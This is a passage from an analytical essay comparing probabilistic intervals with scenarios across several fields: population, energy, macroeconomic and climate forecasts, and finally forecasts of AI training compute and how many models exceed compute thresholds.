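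The Norwegian forecasts did badly because of migration. After the European Union expanded eastwards, far more workers moved to Norway from the Baltic states and Eastern Europe than forecasters had expected, and both forecasts were too low from around 2005. The UPE researchers had based their estimates of uncertainty on how much birth, death and migration rates had varied in the past, which included no comparable opening of borders.

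Keilman nevertheless rates the UPE forecast for Norway above the earlier one because its intervals were narrower. He uses a modified score, where lower is better, that rises no more for a miss of 100,000 people than for an interval 100,000 people wider. This encourages overconfidence, because narrowing an interval lowers the score if the outcome still falls inside and never raises it if the outcome falls outside.

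The earlier forecast had the better ordinary interval score after 15 years. That comparison isn't entirely fair either, because the earlier forecast reached its fifteenth year in 2011, when the extra migration had been accumulating for only about six years. In 2018 the two scores were close, at 0.564 for the earlier forecast and 0.513 for UPE, although the earlier forecast was 22 years old.

The Dutch population was outside both forecasts' intervals for a few years up to 2011, then moved back inside. Both forecasts would therefore have failed a check in 2010 and passed one in 2018.

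The French forecast had a simpler problem, which was that its starting population was too low. The UPE researchers used the 2003 figure available at the time, 59.635 million, which statisticians later revised to 60.102 million. The difference of 467,000 was less than 1% of the population, but the researchers had treated the starting figure as certain, so their intervals for the first few years were too narrow to allow for the error. When Keilman moved the intervals up by 467,000, the scores improved greatly. He recommends simulating the starting population too when it is uncertain. Forecasters of data-centre demand have a more uncertain starting figure, since EPRI's estimates for 2024 range from 177 to 192 TWh.

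Even the recorded outcomes can be uncertain. Dutch statistics show net immigration of 214,000 people from 2003 to 2009, but only 17,000 after corrections for errors in the population register and other adjustments. For France, similar corrections raise the figure from 601,000 to 884,000. A migration forecast could therefore look accurate or inaccurate depending on which official number a researcher used.

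Alho and Keilman (2026), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, examined births, deaths and migration separately in a forecast for Norway from 2003 to 2023. Net migration forecasts were consistently the least accurate. Birth forecasts seemed to lose accuracy much faster than death forecasts beyond 20 years. One likely reason is that most of the women who will give birth in the next 20 years are already alive. After that, a forecaster has to predict both the number of potential mothers and how many children each will have, and an error in forecasting today's births carries over into the next generation.

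We can't learn much about longer forecasts from existing tests, and forecasters disagree widely about how uncertain those forecasts are. The UPE forecast for France gives an 80% interval of 56.5 to 82.2 million for 2050, 47 years after it started. Keilman contrasts this with a more recent forecast by Vianney Costemalle, which gives an 80% interval of 68.1 to 75.0 million for 2070, after 46 years. The intervals are 25.7 million and 6.9 million wide, respectively.

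The forecasts' different target years don't explain why one interval is almost four times as wide as the other. If the UPE researchers are right about the uncertainty 46 years ahead, an interval as narrow as Costemalle's would contain only about 27% of outcomes, even if its middle value were right. Both intervals are labelled 80%, so a user can't tell from the label which to trust. France's official variants for 2070 also span a very wide range, from 66.1 to 87.6 million, but the statisticians who published them gave no probability for that range.

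### Correcting intervals with past errors

A forecaster who finds that past intervals were too narrow can widen the next ones. Duerst, Schöley and colleagues did this for Finnish fertility in *Calibrating Probabilistic Forecast Paths on Past Forecast Errors*.

The researchers started with a model in which women keep postponing births, but the postponement slows and stops by 2050. Postponement temporarily lowers the birth rate, so fertility in the model rises again as it ends. They used the model to forecast past decades in Finland, Sweden and Norway from the data available before each period, and recorded the ratio of actual to predicted fertility. They then fitted a distribution to these errors, allowing it to widen over time and to be asymmetric.

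Finally, they adjusted 5,000 simulated paths for Finland to match the distribution of past errors. If a path was at the 30th percentile of the original simulations in 2040, for example, they moved it to the 30th percentile of the corrected distribution for that year. They did this for every year, so each path kept its rank. Other researchers can feed these paths into models of pensions or school places, which they can't do with only the upper and lower limits of an interval.

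The correction greatly improved the 80% intervals when the researchers tested them over 47 years:

| Method | Coverage of 80% intervals | Average width (children per woman) | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47% | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| Original model, corrected with past errors | 75% | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Birth rates stay at their latest level | 70% | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The corrected intervals contained more outcomes even though they were narrower on average. Like the UN's variants, the original intervals were too narrow in the early years. They also tended to be too high, because the expected recovery in fertility often did not happen. The correction made the intervals wider at the start, made them widen more slowly over time, and lowered them.

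Assuming that birth rates would stay the same also did much better than the original model. The demographers had good biological reasons to expect the delays to end, but this reasoning made the forecast worse until they used past errors to correct it.

The test was partly circular because most of the test years were also in the data used for the correction. Duerst and colleagues kept Denmark out of the correction entirely, but it was only one of the four countries in the test. The method also relies on future errors resembling past ones in a few Nordic countries. Its forecast for Finland in 2070 has a median of 1.44 children per woman and a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 1.7. Before the correction, the median was 1.56.

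### The recent fall in fertility

Finnish fertility fell to a record low of 1.26 children per woman in 2023. Duerst and colleagues say demographic theories did not foresee the decline, which was not simply a result of women having children later. Fertility has fallen much further in South Korea, from about 1.2 children per woman in 2005–2010 to an average of about 0.8 since 2020.

The UN modellers' original equation for countries recovering from low fertility gives an idea of how unexpected South Korea's decline was. For a country that starts at 1.2 children per woman, with a long-run level of 2.1, the equation predicts 1.47 after 15 years, with an 80% interval of 1.27 to 1.67 and a 95% interval of 1.16 to 1.77. South Korea's fertility of 0.8 is far below both intervals. These are not the UN's own intervals for South Korea, because the country had not met the model's conditions for a recovery.

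The assumed recovery explains only part of the miss. If we lower the long-run level to 1.2, so that the equation predicts no recovery, the 95% interval is still 0.89 to 1.51. The random errors in the equation were also too small. Raftery and colleagues had estimated them from 54 five-year periods in 21 countries (19 in Europe, plus the United States and Singapore), all included because their fertility had already started to rise. A sample chosen this way can't show how far fertility might fall in a country where it has not recovered.

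China's fertility was also well below the UN's expectations. The 2019 revision projected about 1.7 children per woman for 2020–2025, but the UN now estimates that the rate was only about 1.0 in 2023. Even a low variant set half a child below the medium projection would have been too high. In Chile, fertility fell from about 1.8 in 2010 to about 1.2 in 2023, so a medium projection that kept the 2010 rate would have been more than half a child too high.

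The UN has lowered its forecast for the world in response. Its 2024 revision projects 10.2 billion people in 2100, about 700 million fewer than it projected a decade earlier, partly because fertility in China and some other large countries was lower than expected. A 2014 analysis of the earlier projections gave an 80% interval of 9.6 to 12.3 billion, so the new figure is still inside the old interval. This is reassuring, but it only compares two forecasts, and the interval can't be checked against the actual population until 2100.

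These surprises don't clearly favour either format. In the South Korean example, a low variant set half a child below the prediction of 1.47 would have been 0.97, which is still too high but closer to the outcome than 1.16, the bottom of the 95% interval. This is because the variant's width didn't depend on how steady fertility had been in Europe. But the half-child rule is too narrow where fertility is high, and an interval's assumptions are easier to correct, as the dispute over the long-run level of 2.1 showed.

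These figures also don't show that intervals are better. The corrected Finnish intervals contained 75% of outcomes and the UN's regional variants at most 40%, but the Finnish figure is for fertility in a few rich countries with excellent records, while the UN's is for the populations of whole regions, some with poor data. Forecasters using either format would have missed Norway's extra migration unless someone had thought to include it.

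A fair comparison needs both formats for the same country, projected year and publication date. The UN's projections now provide this. *Developing and implementing the UN's probabilistic population projections*, by Alexander and Raftery, notes that the UN has included probabilistic results in its regular revisions since 2015. But most people alive today were born before then, so the outcomes so far only weakly test what either format implies for 2050 or 2100.

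## How ranges held up in energy, economics and climate

Forecasts of energy, prices and emissions are a closer comparison for AI forecasts than population forecasts are, and some are old enough to check. Population forecasters have an easier job because most of the people who will be alive in 2040 have already been born. Gas prices, by contrast, can change within a year because of a new drilling technique or a war, and governments can change policy just as quickly.

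### Turning past energy errors into intervals

The US government's energy statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), publishes an outlook each year. Its reference case assumes that current laws stay in force, and several other scenarios use different assumptions about, for example, economic growth or oil prices. The agency assigns no probabilities to any of these cases. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested whether ranges based on the agency's past errors would have been better. They used forecasts of 18 quantities, including oil production, coal prices and electricity sales, from outlooks going back to 1982.

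Like the demographers who built intervals from old population forecasts, they assumed that new errors would resemble past ones. They measured each error as a proportion of the outcome:

error = forecast / actual − 1.

Kaack and colleagues then grouped the errors by how many years ahead the forecast was. Dividing the new forecast by (1 + error) turns each past error into a possible outcome. For prices, which can triple but can't fall by more than 100%, they used the logarithm of forecast / actual instead.

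They compared four ways to build a distribution from these ingredients:

- the past errors as they stand, including any tendency to be too high or too low;
- the same errors, shifted so that the middle one is zero;
- a normal distribution around the reference case, with the standard deviation of the past errors;
- a normal distribution whose standard deviation comes from how much the quantity itself changed in the past, which requires no record of forecasts.

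The third option needs only one number for each quantity and distance. With the standard deviations that Kaack and colleagues calculated, the 80% intervals around the reference case for natural gas are:

| Years after the latest data | Price | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% below to 32% above | 5% below to 6% above |
| 5 | 54% below to 118% above | 11% below to 14% above |
| 10 | 64% below to 177% above | 14% below to 20% above |

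A planner could therefore trust the agency's ten-year forecast of US gas consumption to within about a fifth, but could hardly trust its price forecast at all.

Kaack and colleagues estimated the distributions from data for 1985 to 2002 and tested them on outlooks published between 2003 and 2014. On average, the range between the agency's highest and lowest scenarios contained 13.7% of the outcomes two to nine years ahead.

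Kaack and colleagues also scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score. Like the interval score, it takes account of width, but it applies to a whole distribution:

score = average |X − y| − ½ × average |X − X′|.

Here y is the outcome, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. A lower score is better. Suppose the reference case is 100, the highest and lowest scenarios are 105 and 95, and all three get equal weight, as in Kaack and colleagues' work. If the outcome is 102, the scenarios score 1.8 and a normal distribution centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10 scores 2.5. If the outcome is 120, the scenarios score 17.8 and the normal distribution 14.5. The reference case alone scores 20 for that outcome, so adding two scenarios close to it barely improves the score when the outcome is far away.

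In the real test, the best of the four methods beat the scenarios for all 18 quantities. The normal distribution based on past errors came first for nine quantities and first or second for 14. Past errors were a good guide to the size of future errors, but the agency's past tendency to be too high or too low usually didn't continue, so the unshifted errors came first for only two quantities, coal production and residential energy use.

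This comparison is somewhat unfair to the EIA, which never intended its scenarios to contain a particular share of outcomes. Each scenario changes only one or a few assumptions, so it stays close to the reference case. If six independent and equally important inputs move to the ends of their 80% intervals one at a time, the range contains only about 40% of outcomes. Stacking the limits, by moving all six together, gives a range that contains 99.8%. Readers can't tell from a chart of high and low scenarios which method produced the range.

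Kaack and colleagues therefore also tried a more generous reading of the scenarios, treating the one furthest from the reference case as only one standard deviation away. The best of the four methods still did significantly better than the scenarios for every quantity except petroleum consumption.

The test was small, with at most 11 outcomes for each forecast distance and only five at nine years. It showed that past errors give better ranges than the scenarios did, but not that 80% intervals contained 80% of outcomes. For 10 of the 18 quantities, the reference case was less accurate than assuming no change from the latest figure, partly because long-standing trends such as the growth of electricity sales had stopped. Kaack and colleagues recommend publishing intervals and scenarios together, because scenarios help users understand the assumptions behind a forecast.

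### Solar power and the defence that scenarios depend on policy

The International Energy Agency's projections of solar power are the best-known failure in energy forecasting. In 2010, the main scenario in its annual outlook put world solar capacity at about 180 GW in 2024. The world passed that level in early 2015 and had more than ten times as much by the end of 2024. Capacity was about 23 GW at the end of 2009, so the projection implied growth of around 15% a year, while actual growth was about 34%.

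For years, the agency made the same kind of error. Each edition started from the higher capacity that developers had installed by then, but assumed they would add roughly the same amount each year, even though annual additions kept rising.

The IEA replied that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its main scenario showed what would follow from policies governments had already adopted or announced, and many governments later adopted stronger ones. That scenario was a projection under the definitions used here, and its calculation isn't wrong just because an assumption failed.

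But unexpected policies can't explain all of the error. Solar panel prices fell much faster than the agency assumed, and developers began to build in places where subsidies were small. Policy surprises also went in both directions. Spain, for example, cut its support for solar sharply after 2008. If unexpected policies had been the only problem, some editions should have forecast too much solar.

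An agency could rerun its old model with the policies that governments actually adopted, and any remaining error would come from the model. Without a test like this, it can blame almost any miss on policy. Users who had to decide on power lines or factories also needed to know what was likely to happen, including how policies might change, and the scenario did not include this.

### Economic forecasts up to 50 years ahead

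Economists have enough data to test intervals over much longer periods. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, assembled 136 series, each about 150 years long. The series covered ten variables, including economic growth, inflation and interest rates, in up to 18 countries. For each series, Lunsford and West used six simple models to forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. The first forecasts for economic growth, for instance, used data from 1871 to 1918. They then repeated the forecasts, moving forward one year at a time.

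They tested 68% intervals because a 95% interval should miss so rarely that even 150 years of data would contain too few misses to judge it. The models differ mainly in how long they assume a shock will last. In the simplest, each year is independent of the last. In another, a shock fades over time, and in a third, known as a random walk, it never fades. (The other three use only the slow movements in the data.)

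The right assumption depends on the variable, because economic growth and inflation tend to return to an average, while interest rates and exchange rates can stay high or low for decades. The table gives the median coverage of the 68% intervals for both kinds of variable.

| Assumption about shocks | Variables | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years are independent | Return to an average | 50% | 42% | 27% |
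| Shocks fade | Return to an average | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Shocks are permanent | Return to an average | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Years are independent | Persistent | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| Shocks fade | Persistent | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| Shocks are permanent | Persistent | 70% | 72% | 78% |

Lunsford and West found reasonable calibration at 10 and 25 years when they used a suitable model for each kind of variable, but no well-calibrated model at 50 years.

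Wrong assumptions about persistence hurt calibration far more than forecasting 15 years further ahead. If a forecaster had treated each year's interest rate as independent, their "68%" intervals would have contained the ten-year average only 13% of the time. Good calibration also required wide intervals. For persistent variables 25 years ahead, the random walk's intervals were typically 6.5 times as wide as the simplest model's, but still had better interval scores.

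The 50-year result is harder to interpret because each series contains at most two separate 50-year periods, compared with at most four 25-year periods and ten ten-year periods. Even with ten independent tests, a perfectly calibrated model would typically have coverage between 60% and 80%. The model with fading shocks had coverage between 61% and 80% for the middle half of the series that return to an average, which is about as good as anyone could expect.

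With only two independent tests per series, even a perfect model would have both outcomes inside its intervals for 46% of series and neither inside for 10%. Widely scattered results at 50 years are therefore weak evidence about the models. The fall in median coverage to 54% is better evidence of a real problem, though the countries were not fully independent tests because they shared the same wars and depressions. The US Social Security Administration nevertheless publishes low-cost and high-cost scenarios up to 75 years ahead, and this record can't establish how wide the range between them should be.

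Lunsford and West also chose their models knowing how the 20th century had turned out, whereas the Bank of England published its ranges before the outcomes were known.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, forecasts inflation, economic growth and unemployment up to three years ahead. For about three decades, it showed its uncertainty with fan charts, in which bands of colour spread out from the latest data. The committee expected the outcome to fall in the darkest band 30% of the time and inside the fan 90% of the time.

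*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) describes how the Bank made its fan charts. The staff started with the distribution of the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those from 2020, when the pandemic began. The committee could then widen or narrow the fan, or stretch it in one direction if it thought the risks were lopsided.

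In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) found that the fan charts for inflation were relatively well calibrated and those for economic growth less so. They also tested quantile regressions, which estimate each percentile of the distribution directly from data such as financial conditions. The regressions did better than the fan charts in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes.

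Users most needed help with extreme outcomes. UK inflation peaked at about 11% in late 2022, far above the whole range of the fan chart the Bank of England had published in August 2021. A range can have good coverage over many years and still miss this badly, because a miss of 0.1 percentage points lowers coverage as much as a miss of eight.

In its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), the Bank of England investigated this error by rerunning the August 2021 forecast with the energy prices and other conditions that actually occurred. A similar test would settle the argument about solar power. Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, says in the speech *Central reservations* that energy prices and other global factors explain much of the peak error, and that it would be unfair to blame the forecasters for this.

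That is a good defence of the model but not of the fan, because the Bank had based the fan's width on all its past errors, including those caused by unexpected energy prices. The 90% range was therefore supposed to allow for such surprises. But the errors went back only to 2004, and that period had included no energy shock as large as the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting after this episode and advised it to eliminate the fan charts. He considered past forecast errors a defensible starting point for the fans, but his main objection was that the committee then changed their width and shape with little or no basis in data, which gave a false impression of precision.

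The committee also adjusted the fans for different variables without working out how they should fit together. Becoming less certain about inflation should have affected the fans for unemployment and growth too. Demographers found the same inconsistency in high and low variants. Simulation would remove it, but Bernanke thought it impractical for the Bank to run the hundreds of simulations it would need. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed saw little value in the charts as a way to communicate.

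Another problem was that the committee based the forecast in the middle of the fan on the interest rates that financial markets implied and on the government's announced policies, even when it expected something else. In February 2021, for example, it projected high unemployment because it had to assume that the government would end its pandemic wage subsidies, although most people expected an extension. A 90% range is hard to interpret when the committee doesn't believe the central forecast it surrounds.

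Bernanke recommended publishing the record of past errors, a discussion of the main risks, and selected scenarios. Unlike a fan chart, a scenario could show how the economy might respond to higher energy prices and how the committee would then set interest rates. But most of his objections were to how the Bank drew its fan charts. Fixed rules for using past errors would have dealt with the arbitrary adjustments. Replacing probabilities with words such as "elevated risk" makes it impossible to measure calibration.

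On the day Bernanke's review was published, the Bank of England said it would accept all twelve recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*. For a while it published a central projection alongside several scenarios, as in the February edition of its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). The April edition contained three scenarios and no central forecast, because the conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices so uncertain. Reuters (2026) reported that in the mildest scenario, inflation would peak at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026 and then fall slightly below 2%.

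Taylor says the only recent precedent was in May 2020, when the Bank published a single illustrative scenario for the pandemic. That scenario was the committee's best guess, whereas none of the three in April 2026 was. He argues that scenarios can't supply a baseline probability distribution or replace a view of what is most likely. He also defends the fan chart, blaming its bad reputation mainly on poor central forecasts and poor judgements about the balance of risks.

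A company reading the April report could see what might push inflation up, but it couldn't calculate the chance of inflation above 4%. Even if the committee had no trustworthy probability to offer, it could have published its forecast errors from earlier energy shocks and let readers judge how relevant they were.

Bernanke's review left open whether the committee should publish its own preferred path for interest rates. Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected reactions to the review from people who follow the Bank closely, and report much discussion of this question. The central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand already publish forecasts of their policy rates. If the committee published its path, the central forecast would be closer to what the committee expects, and a range around it would have a clearer meaning.

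### How the highest emissions pathway became the expected future

Climate researchers faced a similar problem with RCP8.5, a scenario that never had a probability. It is the highest of the four Representative Concentration Pathways, which climate modellers adopted around 2011. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other human influences would trap in 2100. The designers spaced the pathways widely to cover the range in published research, and RCP8.5 was near the top of the scenarios that assumed no climate policy.

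Many researchers called RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate scenario, "business as usual". It assumed no new efforts to limit emissions, and modellers found it convenient because strong warming is easy to distinguish from natural variation. Studies of future floods or crop losses presented its results as what would happen if governments did nothing more, and journalists often repeated this. Stephen Schneider had warned in 2001 that users would assign their own probabilities to scenarios if the experts didn't.

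In 2020, climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that this use of RCP8.5 was misleading. The pathway requires the world to burn about five times as much coal by 2100, but coal use was no longer growing quickly and renewable energy had become much cheaper. They thought existing policies would lead to roughly 3°C of warming, compared with almost 5°C in the highest pathway.

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied in the same year that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of RCP8.5, a closer match than any other pathway. They considered RCP8.5 a useful guide up to 2050. Hausfather and Peters answered that this match depended on estimates of land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were heading well below RCP8.5.

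The agreement up to 2020 is weak evidence. All four pathways start from the same emissions and separate slowly, like high and low population variants, so 15 years of data can't show which one the world will follow to 2100. Changes in energy costs and policy are more informative. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that emissions as high as RCP8.5 had a low likelihood, although it noted that natural feedbacks could produce high concentrations from lower emissions. A government designing a flood barrier may therefore still want to test it against extreme warming, as long as nobody presents the result as a forecast.

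Some researchers have offered probabilities instead. In 2017, Adrian Raftery, who also worked on the UN's population method, and colleagues forecast each country's emissions by multiplying three quantities:

emissions = population × income per person × emissions per unit of income.

They simulated each quantity from its past behaviour, which already reflected some climate policy. The median warming by 2100 was 3.2°C, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 4.9°C. An update by Peiran Liu and Raftery in 2021 lowered the median to 2.8°C and narrowed the interval to 2.1 to 3.9°C. RCP8.5 typically produces more than 4°C of warming. If the interval's two tails are equal, the update implies a chance of less than 5% for that much warming.

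In 2018, by contrast, Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus used a survey of experts and statistical models of economic growth to estimate a chance of more than 35% that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those in RCP8.5. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because one concerns temperature and the other concentrations. But a government would plan very differently for a 35% chance of such a future than for a chance below 5%. Both forecasts extend about 80 years ahead, much further than the 25 years at which Lunsford and West found reasonable calibration, so we can't tell from the record which is better.

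A group led by Detlef van Vuuren has designed seven new pathways for the next round of climate models, without giving them probabilities. The highest describes a world that abandons existing climate policies, but its emissions are still well below those of RCP8.5. The group judged RCP8.5's emissions implausible because of climate policy, recent emissions and cheaper renewable energy. An error in one set of scenarios can also spread to another. By expecting solar power to grow slowly, energy modellers made a future full of coal look more plausible than it was.

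### Horizon, stability and past errors

The EIA's scenarios missed most outcomes two to nine years ahead, while simple economic models gave reasonable intervals for averages over 25 years, so how far ahead a forecast looks doesn't alone explain whether its range worked. The time horizon matters more for checking a range, because a forecaster with 30 years of records can test a five-year interval several times but can't test a 50-year interval even once.

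Ranges held up better for processes whose pattern of change stayed fairly stable. Economic growth kept returning to an average through two world wars and the Great Depression, so old data helped forecasters account for new shocks. Solar power had no such average, because cheaper panels led to more installations, which gave manufacturers the experience to make panels cheaper still. A forecaster who assumes the wrong pattern can be badly wrong within ten years, whatever format the forecast takes.

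Past errors were the best source for the width of a range, but the length of the record matters. The EIA's record of errors starts with its outlooks from the early 1980s, so it includes the 1986 collapse in oil prices. The Bank of England's record starts in 2004, which left the Bank unprepared for 2022. AI forecasters have a shorter record than either, and the quantities they forecast behave more like solar capacity than like economic growth. If they borrow the method, they should use it for forecasts a few years ahead and treat the resulting width as a minimum.

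## Forecasts of AI compute, data and electricity

Researchers have published ranges for three main inputs to AI: training compute, available training text, and data centres' electricity use. Most of these forecasts are one to four years old and run to 2028 or later, so nobody can fully score them yet. But we can already see what each range leaves out and, in some cases, what has happened since it was published.

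### How fast training compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. That interval shows uncertainty about the past average growth rate. It isn't a prediction interval for next year, because growth in a single year can be far from the average even if we know the average exactly.

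Epoch AI's estimate has changed little. It was four- to fivefold in 2024, and *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used 4.6-fold. But these estimates share most of their data, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the trend will continue.

The latest data fit the trend less well. In September 2026, the largest known training run was still xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, the record would have risen about thirteenfold between February 2025 and September 2026, but it rose by less than 10%.

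Some of the gap may come from secrecy, since developers now publish fewer details of their training. But there was also a real pause in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Developers had also found that they could improve existing models much more cheaply by training them to reason through problems. Josh You doesn't expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

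### Why the range after four years depends on how growth varies

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% range of 3x to 8x for growth in training compute over one year. The median is √(3 × 8), or about 4.9x, if the distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. After four years the median is 576x, but the range around it depends on how one year's growth is related to the next year's.

If the unknown growth rate is the same every year, the limits are 3⁴ and 8⁴, so the 80% range is 81x to 4,096x. If each year is an independent draw, fast years partly offset slow ones, and the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale doubles over four years instead of quadrupling. The upper limit for one year is 1.63 times the median, so for four years it is 1.63², or 2.67, times the median. The 80% range is therefore 216x to 1,536x.

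| How growth varies | 80% range after four years | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown but constant rate | 81x to 4,096x | 51 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between any two years | 122x to about 2,700x | 22 |
| Independent draw each year | 216x to 1,536x | 7 |

AI is probably closer to the constant-rate case, because the main causes of fast or slow growth last for years, including investors' willingness to pay for larger models and the supply of chips and power. But some variation cancels out, such as when a company releases an unusually large model one year and a smaller one the next, or catches up after a pause to build data centres. The middle row may therefore be a reasonable description, but six years of rapid growth is too short a period to determine whether the correlation is 0.3 or 0.8. The long economic series showed how large an error a wrong assumption about this can cause.

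None of these ranges allows for a limit on growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and its *AI scaling* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year while the available compute grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that compute doubles every year. A run that took 2% of the world's AI compute would take 32% four years later. Developers also need chips to serve their users, so growth is more likely to fall below the trend than rise above it. A good interval would therefore extend further downwards than upwards.

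Epoch AI has also estimated the largest training run that chip production could support in 2030. Its central estimate is 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP by mid-2030, above the central estimate but within the range. The top of the range is fifty times the bottom, which makes it about as wide as the constant-rate range in the table, even though it covers uncertainty about only one constraint.

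### How many models will be above a compute threshold

Regulators want to know how many models will be large enough for their rules to apply. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above several thresholds. These are their medians for the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets:

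| Threshold (FLOP) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning simulated the future 1,000 times. Each run draws a growth rate for total AI compute, the largest model's share of training compute, and a number that determines how the rest is divided between bigger and smaller models. Other assumptions are the same in every run, such as the share of AI compute used to train released models, which is 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Kumar and Manning say public estimates of this share vary widely. They test other values separately, but the published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

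Kumar and Manning's growth rate is a weighted average of two figures. One analysis projected that total AI compute would grow 3.4-fold a year, while the historical data showed training compute growing 6.3-fold a year. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective, and got 4.1. They then added random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 95% of draws are between 3.1 and 5.1.

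Averaging the two growth rates removes most of the difference between them from the forecast. Compute would grow 134-fold in four years at the lower rate and 1,575-fold at the higher one, but the simulation almost never draws a rate as high as 6.3-fold a year. If Kumar and Manning had used the lower rate in three-quarters of their runs and the higher rate in the rest, the intervals would have covered both rates. The weights would still have been subjective, but readers could have seen what they implied.

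The historical record is also short. Kumar and Manning say it often gives them only six data points for calibrating an input. If yearly values are independent draws from one distribution, a seventh value is as likely as any of the others to be the highest or the lowest. It therefore has a two in seven chance of falling outside the range of the first six, so that range is only a 71% interval.

For the largest model's share, they excluded one year's value of 78% as an outlier, and the other values ranged from about 10% to 50%. They lowered the bottom of this range to 5%, then chose a distribution that puts about 95% of draws between 5% and 50%. Six or seven years of data are too few to justify putting 95% of the probability in that range.

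Kumar and Manning tested the model on 2020 to 2023, and all 24 observed counts fell inside the 90% intervals. They consider this strong evidence for the forecast, but they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years. Many of the counts also overlap, and four were zeros that were almost certain to fall inside the intervals.

The counts since then are too uncertain to show whether the forecast was right. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, the latest of them from mid-2025, which is already more than the 32 at the bottom of the interval for the end of that year. If the list is right, the forecast for 2025 could be too low but not too high. But Epoch AI labels ten of the 33 estimates speculative, and it can't rule out another 22 models. The count in mid-2025 could therefore be anything from 23 to 55, and it should be reported as an interval too. When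 developers don't publish enough detail, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from a model's test scores, and these estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The list gives figures above 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and Grok 4 is a third model above that threshold. Three is the bottom of the interval for the end of 2025, though several other models have no published estimate. If You's prediction that nobody will complete a 10²⁷ run before 2027 is right, the count for 2026 will be zero, below the median but inside the interval.

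A month after Kumar and Manning, Epoch AI published a forecast that uses both scenarios and intervals. The scenarios make different assumptions about investment in the largest training run, the number of notable models each year, and how many of those models are close to the largest in size. Within each scenario, a simulation varies chip performance per dollar, the length of training runs and the spread of model sizes to produce an 80% interval.

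| Scenario | Largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, start of 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

As in the study of AI video services, some of the largest uncertainties appear only in the scenarios, not in the intervals. Epoch AI calls its conservative and aggressive scenarios "plausible extremes" but gives them no probabilities. It asked 13 of its staff for 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts of two of the inputs, and used the averages to check its scenarios. Those forecasts could have been a starting point for weighting the scenarios.

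Epoch AI revised its median and aggressive scenarios after checking them against electricity supply. Both needed more power than seemed reasonable, so it halved the aggressive scenario's investment in 2030, which had been $2 trillion, and cut the median scenario's by about a third, to $200 billion. Training in the revised aggressive scenario would still need 700 gigawatts, although Epoch AI expected all the world's AI data centres to have only about 100. It considers this scenario plausible but unlikely.

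The two forecasts disagree, although both rely mainly on the same database. Epoch AI's median forecast is about 80 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2028. Kumar and Manning's median for the same date is 47, and the top of their 90% interval is 81. Someone who trusted that interval would consider Epoch AI's median close to the highest plausible count.

A threshold set relative to the largest model would avoid much of this problem. Kumar and Manning also forecast how many new models each year will have at least a tenth of the largest model's compute. The median stays between 14 and 16 from 2025 to 2028, and the 90% interval widens only from 7–25 to 7–35. Faster growth raises the compute of the largest model and its competitors together, so an error in the growth rate has little effect on the count.

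### When training text might run out

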